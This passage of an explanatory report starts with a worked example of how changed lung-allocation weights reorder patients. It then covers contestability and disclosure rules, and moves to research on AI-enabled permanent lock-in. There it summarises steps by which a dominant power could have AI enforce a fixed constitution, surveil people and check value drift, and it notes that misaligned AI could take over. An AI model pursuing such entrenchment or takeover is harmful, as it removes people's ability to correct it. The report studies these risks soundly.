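The woman's 200 days give a rating of 0.137, or 3.42 points with a weight of 25. The rating for survival after surgery is simply 1,460 ÷ 1,826, or about 0.8. With OPTN's published scales for blood type and distance, their scores are:

| | Woman, 2023 | Man, 2023 | Woman, 2026 | Man, 2026 |
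|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 3.42 | 0.81 | 3.23 | 0.76 |
| Survival after surgery | 19.99 | 19.99 | 18.88 | 18.88 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Distance | 7.69 | 9.99 | 6.75 | 14.76 |
| **Total** | **36.10** | **31.09** | **33.58** | **34.69** |

Under the 2023 rules the woman gets the first offer, and under the 2026 rules the man does. Neither patient's health has changed.

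The man ranks ahead of the woman only when both the weights and the distance scale change. With the 2026 weights and the old distance scale, the woman would still lead by 38.36 to 34.91. With the old weights and the new distance scale, she would lead by 32.91 to 30.94. A register that lists only the weights would therefore miss part of the assumption.

### Research on contestability by design

OPTN's published formula helps people argue about the whole system, but a patient who thinks her own score is wrong also needs other features. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that a right to contest a decision is of little use if the system's builders gave no one a way to intervene. He wanted designers to plan for challenges at every stage of development, an approach called **contestability by design**.

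Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), based on a review of earlier research. They list five features of a contestable system:

- safeguards against harmful behaviour
- ways for people to influence a decision while the system is making it
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the system

They also recommend working practices such as inviting disagreement during development and continuing to check quality after launch. Under the framework, the clinic would let the woman who scored 57 correct her record before the score becomes final and appeal the score afterwards.

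There is little evidence that this works. In *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants a video about an imaginary city whose residents could dispute the use of camera-equipped cars. The civil servants doubted that cities had the staff and skills to handle such disputes, or that residents could easily take part. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about a fictional loan decision. People thought the procedure was fairer when the applicant could contest the result, but human oversight made no detectable difference. Neither study measured whether challenges corrected mistakes. An institution could test this by giving some offices the new features first and comparing how many errors each office finds and fixes.

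### Rules on assessment and disclosure

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, it has to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review and explanation, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department has to update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.

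The government amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply. But departments fill in their own questionnaires, so the person answering may benefit from a low score. The directive also doesn't cover most Canadian hospitals, which are a provincial responsibility.

In the United States, one federal rule covers disclosure and another covers discrimination. Since January 2025, the disclosure rule has required companies that supply a predictive tool with their federally certified health-record software to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool, including its purpose, inputs, testing and maintenance. This would help an investigator find that a tool was trained to predict a label such as future cost, but the rule doesn't require companies to justify the trade-off behind a threshold. In December 2025, HHS proposed scrapping the requirement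 as part of a larger cut in its certification rules. A hospital that signs a contract in late 2026 should include the same disclosure requirements in the contract, so that it still receives the information if the proposal becomes final.

The discrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, hospitals and insurers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient-care tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, which left the duties on race, age and disability in place. However, checking a tool's inputs for race would have missed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The rule's general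 ban on discrimination could still apply, but someone would first have to compare the tool's results between groups.

### Objections to easy revision

Making a system easy to revise can help the people who already control it. OPTN's board overrode its own specialists with one vote, while patients could only write letters. An expiry date is a useful safeguard because it lets an institution act quickly but forces it to defend the change later. The lung policy's expiry clause won't be tested until 2027, and the history of the Patriot Act suggests that renewal can be too easy.

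Twelve months may also be too short to detect harm. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data, told the lung committee that deaths on the waiting list are so uncommon that small changes are hard to detect quickly, especially in small groups. The representative added that patients may become sicker before surgery without appearing in the death figures. OPTN plans monthly figures on transplants and deaths by height, blood type and other characteristics. OPTN (2026) reports that in June 2026 a board member was still asking about a dashboard that would show how often lungs went to patients out of order. The board could make renewal more demanding by announcing in advance which results, such as a fall in transplants for short patients, would lead it to let the change lapse.

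Frequent changes also make treatment less equal. The woman in the example would have received the first offer on 6 May and lost it on 7 May. Some of this inequality is unavoidable, because preventing it entirely would mean never correcting a bad rule. An institution can limit the problem by making routine changes together on one fixed date a year and correcting only urgent faults sooner. Some evidence from transplant policy supports this. According to one member of the lung committee, HRSA's graphs showed that compliance fell temporarily whenever the rules for any organ changed, perhaps because staff needed time to adjust. Each change also leaves less time to measure the effect of the previous one.

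Consultation can also be an empty formality. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote to HRSA and OPTN in February with other organisations to ask how the lung decision had been made and when the public could comment. OPTN acknowledged the letter, but the groups reported no substantive reply and had to resubmit it through a formal complaints process. The new weights were already in force when the comment period opened. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) strongly opposed both the change and the way the board had made it. By late June, nearly 350 people had also sent comments through the Foundation's website, which offered a template letter. Hundreds of similar letters show that patients care, but they probably give the board less useful information than a few detailed accounts of who would lose a transplant.

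Even a timely consultation may favour people with resources. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied comments on proposed US federal rules. They found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted, but found little evidence that other commenters had the same influence. Yurrita and colleagues' result is also a concern, because a chance to object can make a procedure seem fairer even if no objection ever succeeds.

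An institution can guard against this by asking for comments before it decides, paying patients for their time and publishing a written answer to each main objection. It should also publish how many objections led to a change. The institution may still not listen, but a court, a legislature or a later board can check the record of objections and answers. The lung committee's published votes already allow some of this checking, since patient groups could use them to point out that the board had acted against its own specialists' advice.

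## Whether entrenchment in institutions could become permanent

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could let an institution keep its values for millions of years. By comparison, the American poverty line is about sixty years old, and the new weights for donor lungs should lapse in 2027 if OPTN's board does nothing. The researchers are describing machines far more capable than a clinic's scoring software, and governments far more powerful than a transplant network. If the researchers are right, people could lose the chance to correct a moral mistake before anyone had noticed it.

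### Definitions of permanent lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if a very well-informed observer would be notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. For example, if five constitutions each had a 20% chance of eventually governing the world before a war, and one of them had a 98% chance after it, the war would have locked in that constitution.

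The philosopher Toby Ord had instead defined lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it is often unclear who is able to change what. If engineers build a ruler's robots so that they never want a change, it is hard to say whether the robots could make one. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash ruler's decision from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and would still listen to a good argument.

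The definition used for the clinic separates those cases, since an assumption that people would choose again isn't locked in. But it works badly for a dictator who would choose the same rule every year for a thousand years. The rule wouldn't count as locked in, even though only he could ever change it.

William MacAskill, another philosopher, prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he uses it for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a large part of civilisation's future, and that predictably make that future better or worse. He finds "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that nobody can change course, when he is just as worried about powerful people who could change course and never will. It also suggests that everything stays the same. If either the United States or China dominated the world, its government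 might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country had won could still affect how well things went.

### How an institution could preserve its values

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that very long-lasting institutions would then be feasible, and say much less about how likely they are. MacAskill illustrates the idea with a government that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever:

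1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AI authority over police and military robots, and the task of preventing anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it starts up an original copy to check that they still follow the constitution.

He compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

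The claim that values can be stored reliably is the easiest part of the argument to defend. A stored mind could answer questions about a new technology, which the people who wrote the Bible can't do, even though their text survives. Computers can also correct copying errors. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage and a computer keeps three copies. A majority vote goes wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it happens about once in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

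Giving an AI the intended values in the first place is much harder, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. They expect the problem to be easier for an institution seeking stability, because it would need only human-level AI, could accept slow and expensive methods, and could tolerate small differences from what its founders wanted. If developers fail even at this easier version, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, which would be a different disaster.

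An AI that starts with the right values might still lose them as it learns. To guard against this, an institution could brief several fresh copies of the original AI in different ways, let them debate a hard case and follow the majority. It would still have to decide which changes in values count as drift. Suppose the original AI excludes some group from its concern, and a later version, after learning more about that group, wants to include it. The later version may have been corrupted or may have learned something important, and no engineering test can determine which. A cautious institution could avoid the problem by banning the kinds of philosophy that might change its AIs' minds, but this could preserve even incoherent values.

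AI could also replace the people whose changing views have undermined past governments. Leaders die and their successors disagree with them, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. It isn't clear how much leaders' deaths alone matter. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Automating the army might do more to entrench a government than making its leader immortal.

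Finally, the institution has to keep rivals out. In principle, it could have a separate AI watch each person. The paper estimates that, at 2022 prices, renting enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for each person watched. According to the paper, the price is likely to fall steeply, and much less surveillance would probably be enough.

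| Premise | Kind of claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can store complex values without loss | Technical | Little, once AGI exists |
| Developers can give an AI the intended values | Technical | No reliable method exists yet |
| Checks against the original can prevent drift | Technical and moral | Somebody has to decide what counts as drift |
| AI can do the work of officials, soldiers and heirs | Technical and political | People may refuse to hand over these roles |
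| A dominant power can keep rivals out | Political | No power may become dominant |
| People in power will want permanence | Political and moral | They may prefer to keep their options open |

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and rivals solid but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. The society would have to be willing to give up growth, new technology and some kinds of thought, which few governments have wanted.

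### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this **lock-in escape velocity**, by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

The idea depends on two things, how much longer each period is than the last and whether the risk of losing power falls. The table follows a government through 20 periods, starting with one of 10 years:

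| Each new period | Total time | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, 10% risk of losing power | 200 years | 12% |
| Twice as long, 10% risk | About 10 million years | 12% |
| Twice as long, risk halves each time from 10% | About 10 million years | 81% |

These numbers are only an illustration, but the result depends mostly on the doubling. Without it, a regime that renews its hold on the same terms will probably be gone within two centuries. Past rulers had strong reasons to lengthen their hold on power but rarely managed it for long, so the argument holds only if AI changes that pattern.

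*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that entrenchment can also deepen without a plan. A group might begin by securing its position and only later start to fix particular laws or values. The American poverty line also became entrenched without a plan.

### What institutional software has to do with it

A clinic's cutoff of 60 won't be permanent. If ordinary software contributes to permanent lock-in at all, it probably does so indirectly, by changing people's habits, by removing the people and procedures that revise rules, or by supplying the standards that more capable systems start from.

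People who get into the habit of deferring to software in small matters may come to defer in large ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. It also points out that people often delegate while keeping ways to take authority back, so dependence needn't end in a loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a cycle in which AI speeds up business, managers need more AI to keep pace, and essential infrastructure eventually can't do without it.

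People follow bad advice from software in individual cases, as the radiologists did, though in the Dutch experiments they were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But nobody has shown that trusting a risk score makes a nurse more willing to let a machine write the law, so that part of the link is conjecture.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could lose the people who keep them responsive, even if no AI seeks power. They claim that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work better, companies and governments would lose much of their reason to look after people, and companies that profit from the change could use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

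Some institutions already have fewer people who can revise a decision. Arkansas's nurses lost the power to adjust hours of care, and the Dutch grants office replaced its case officers with clerks and programmers. However, the disabled people who sued Idaho and Arkansas had little economic power, and judges still protected them, so institutions can serve people whose labour they don't need. Those judges were human and answered to laws that human voters could influence. Healthcare cases can't show whether courts would go on protecting people after most human work had lost its value, because that depends on politics.

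*The AI Risk Spectrum* asks readers to imagine AI systems that had learned their values in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with those values. A medical system of that kind would presumably have classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies the same worry to the present. In its scenario, systems built in 2026 give too little weight to the possible suffering of digital minds, and by 2050, when people recognise the mistake, the systems are too entrenched to modify. The paper supports this scenario with equations that describe an imagined future, so it is speculation rather than a forecast from data.

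*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, accepts that early technical and ethical choices will shape later AI. Old standards also shape new ones in ordinary medicine. For example, the race-free lung-function equation is a weighted average of the race-specific equations it replaced. But researchers can break with an old standard, as they did with the kidney equation.

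It is much less certain that a particular value would survive many generations of more capable systems. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the values that today's models absorb from human text and training as an "initial seed", and says their long-term survival depends on what happens when systems repeatedly improve themselves. Nobody knows whether that process would preserve them. The values of some current models have changed between versions only months apart.

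The case for a link is strongest where it concerns procedures. Whether or not anything ever becomes permanent, an institution will struggle to correct a more capable system if it can't trace its rules, has no staff who could work without them and keeps no records of the people it turned away.

### Objections to permanent lock-in

MacAskill argues that history could settle into a lasting state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it lands in a slot. Many people who think about the distant future instead expect the effects of present actions to "wash out" as later events overwhelm them, and history seems to support this view, since hardly any government has lasted even a thousand years. MacAskill replies that the main causes of past upheaval could end, because leaders may no longer die, successors may no longer disagree with them and inventors may run out of new technologies.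 He estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as its variance, will fall by about a third this century. That estimate is a personal judgement, and the roulette analogy doesn't show that a lasting state is possible.

Even without AI, some values have outlasted their causes. Kazeev and Phan cite research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional causes disappeared long ago. They conclude that institutions and values sustain each other, and that AI may strengthen or disturb that relationship. The research counts against the idea that all historical influences fade quickly, but it covers centuries at most.

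Rivals are a stronger reason to doubt that entrenchment could become permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it. Rivals can also cause change just by existing. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Similarly, on a small scale, hospitals in Boston and Seattle stopped adjusting kidney results for race years before the national rule changed. No hospital could have changed before the others if they had all depended on one shared system.

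Rivalry between countries would stop only if one power dominated or defence became so easy that no country could conquer another. MacAskill thinks rapid AI progress could well give one country or alliance a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that a global government with AI enforcement and no competitors might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. The argument for permanence is much weaker if several powers remain and keep influencing one another, though each might still entrench its own values at home.

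New generations are another source of change. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. But if most future minds are AI systems, their designers will choose what those minds value. A dictator who chose his subjects' values might not even need surveillance, because they would sincerely approve of him. Nothing would then be locked in by the test of endorsement, which is a good reason to also ask where people's approval came from.

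AI might instead help people find and correct their moral mistakes sooner. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes assistants that represent a person's values in a form the person can inspect and contest. A hospital could use such an assistant to show where its rules conflict with what its patients and staff care about. But the paper warns that assistants could misread people's values or nudge them towards simpler aims that are easier to optimise, and it describes distinguishing moral help from subtle manipulation as an unsolved research problem. The mathematical model of users who trust a language model too much points to the related danger that people could collectively become certain for bad reasons.

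Careful reflection might also lead very different institutions to the same moral conclusions, for example if there are moral facts to discover. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously. If reflection does have this effect, lock-in of bad values would be a risk mainly in institutions that refused to reflect.

Some values deserve protection from change. Few people want a future government to be able to bring back slavery by a simple majority, and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation is of little use if it lapses once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. People could then reconsider most rules, but the means of doing so would be protected. The founders would still have to make moral choices about who votes and what counts as reflection.

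### Why reversibility has value

The case for keeping rules reversible is stronger if some of today's confident moral views are badly wrong. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that some probably are. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

His first argument is historical. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members thought acceptable. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. The present generation is very unlikely to be the first with no such blind spots.

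He also argues from the sheer number of ways to go wrong. Suppose that someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 separate issues, that current practice isn't catastrophic. The issues might include the treatment of animals, prisoners and the world's poor. If the 15 judgements are independent:

chance that none is catastrophically wrong = 0.95^15 ≈ 46%

The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 54%. That figure depends heavily on the 15 judgements being independent. If a single flaw in people's moral thinking makes them all wrong together, the chance is only 5%. If no two catastrophes could happen at once, it is 15 × 5%, or 75%. Williams thinks 54% is too low, because a full list would be longer and some of the mistakes exclude each other, as when punishment is either too harsh or too lenient. He chose the 5% figures as an illustration, so the calculation mainly shows how small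 doubts add up.

A society can't insure itself against every possible mistake separately. It may be spending too much on one duty and too little on another, and there may be a wrong nobody has thought of. Williams therefore recommends preparing in general ways, by speeding up moral and scientific progress and keeping society flexible enough to act on what it learns. He wants governments to save money for reform, and he wants designers of everything from cities to appliances to make later changes easy.

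His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. He criticises Prohibition for a similar reason. Congress wrote the ban on alcohol into the Constitution instead of giving itself the power to ban alcohol by ordinary law, so later legislators who had seen the results needed far more than a majority to end it.

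Williams assumes that there are moral truths that a whole society can get wrong. A reader who rejects that assumption can still value reversibility, because people often regret a rule once they learn what it does. But flexibility also has drawbacks. For faster progress, Williams would consider sacrificing some privacy and having the medical system put keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the elderly. Many patients would call the second a moral mistake. He concedes that such extreme measures might need reversing one day.

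### Temporary commitments and their difficulties

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period unless people reauthorise them. He thinks this is especially suitable for questions that nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as what rights AI systems should have. The period could be 20 years, or it could be measured by how much work computers have done, to allow for very rapid change. If AI produced 50 years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, a 20-year law would last through a thousand years' worth of change.

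MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to take part. MacAskill cautions that he hasn't examined his proposals in depth and expects many of them to be misguided.

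The idea is an old one. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, roughly the time in which a majority of the adults alive when it passed would have died. In February 1790, Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, raised objections that still apply:

- Regular rewriting would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and a country could find itself without a government if nobody agreed in time.
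- Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people who were quick to exploit the uncertainty would gain at the expense of everyone else.
- Some obligations ought to pass to later generations, because those generations share the benefit. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion is one example.

Madison also noticed that the difficulty of passing laws normally protects people from oppressive new ones, but can leave them with no law at all when good laws expire. A hospital would have this problem if its rule for sharing out scarce beds lapsed during an epidemic.

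Madison preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. This is practical, but silence is weak evidence of consent when people don't know there is a rule to object to, as at the clinic. He still admired Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on a generation tempted to burden its successors, and thought it useful in particular cases. Setting expiry dates only for new and uncertain rules fits that view better than setting them for every rule.

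MacAskill also hopes to use escape velocity for good. He suggests that the country leading in AI might pause development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders found they needed more time. A global convention might likewise write a constitution that lasted only a year. One reader of his post warned that people who oppose regulation may treat a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, and so resist even the month. Another, Jacob Watts, pointed out that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

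A partial answer to Watts is to keep every renewal as short as the original term and to let the people who live under the rule vote on each renewal. An AI that can enforce a permanent constitution could presumably enforce an expiry date too, but someone has to instruct it to do so while the people in power can still lose a vote.
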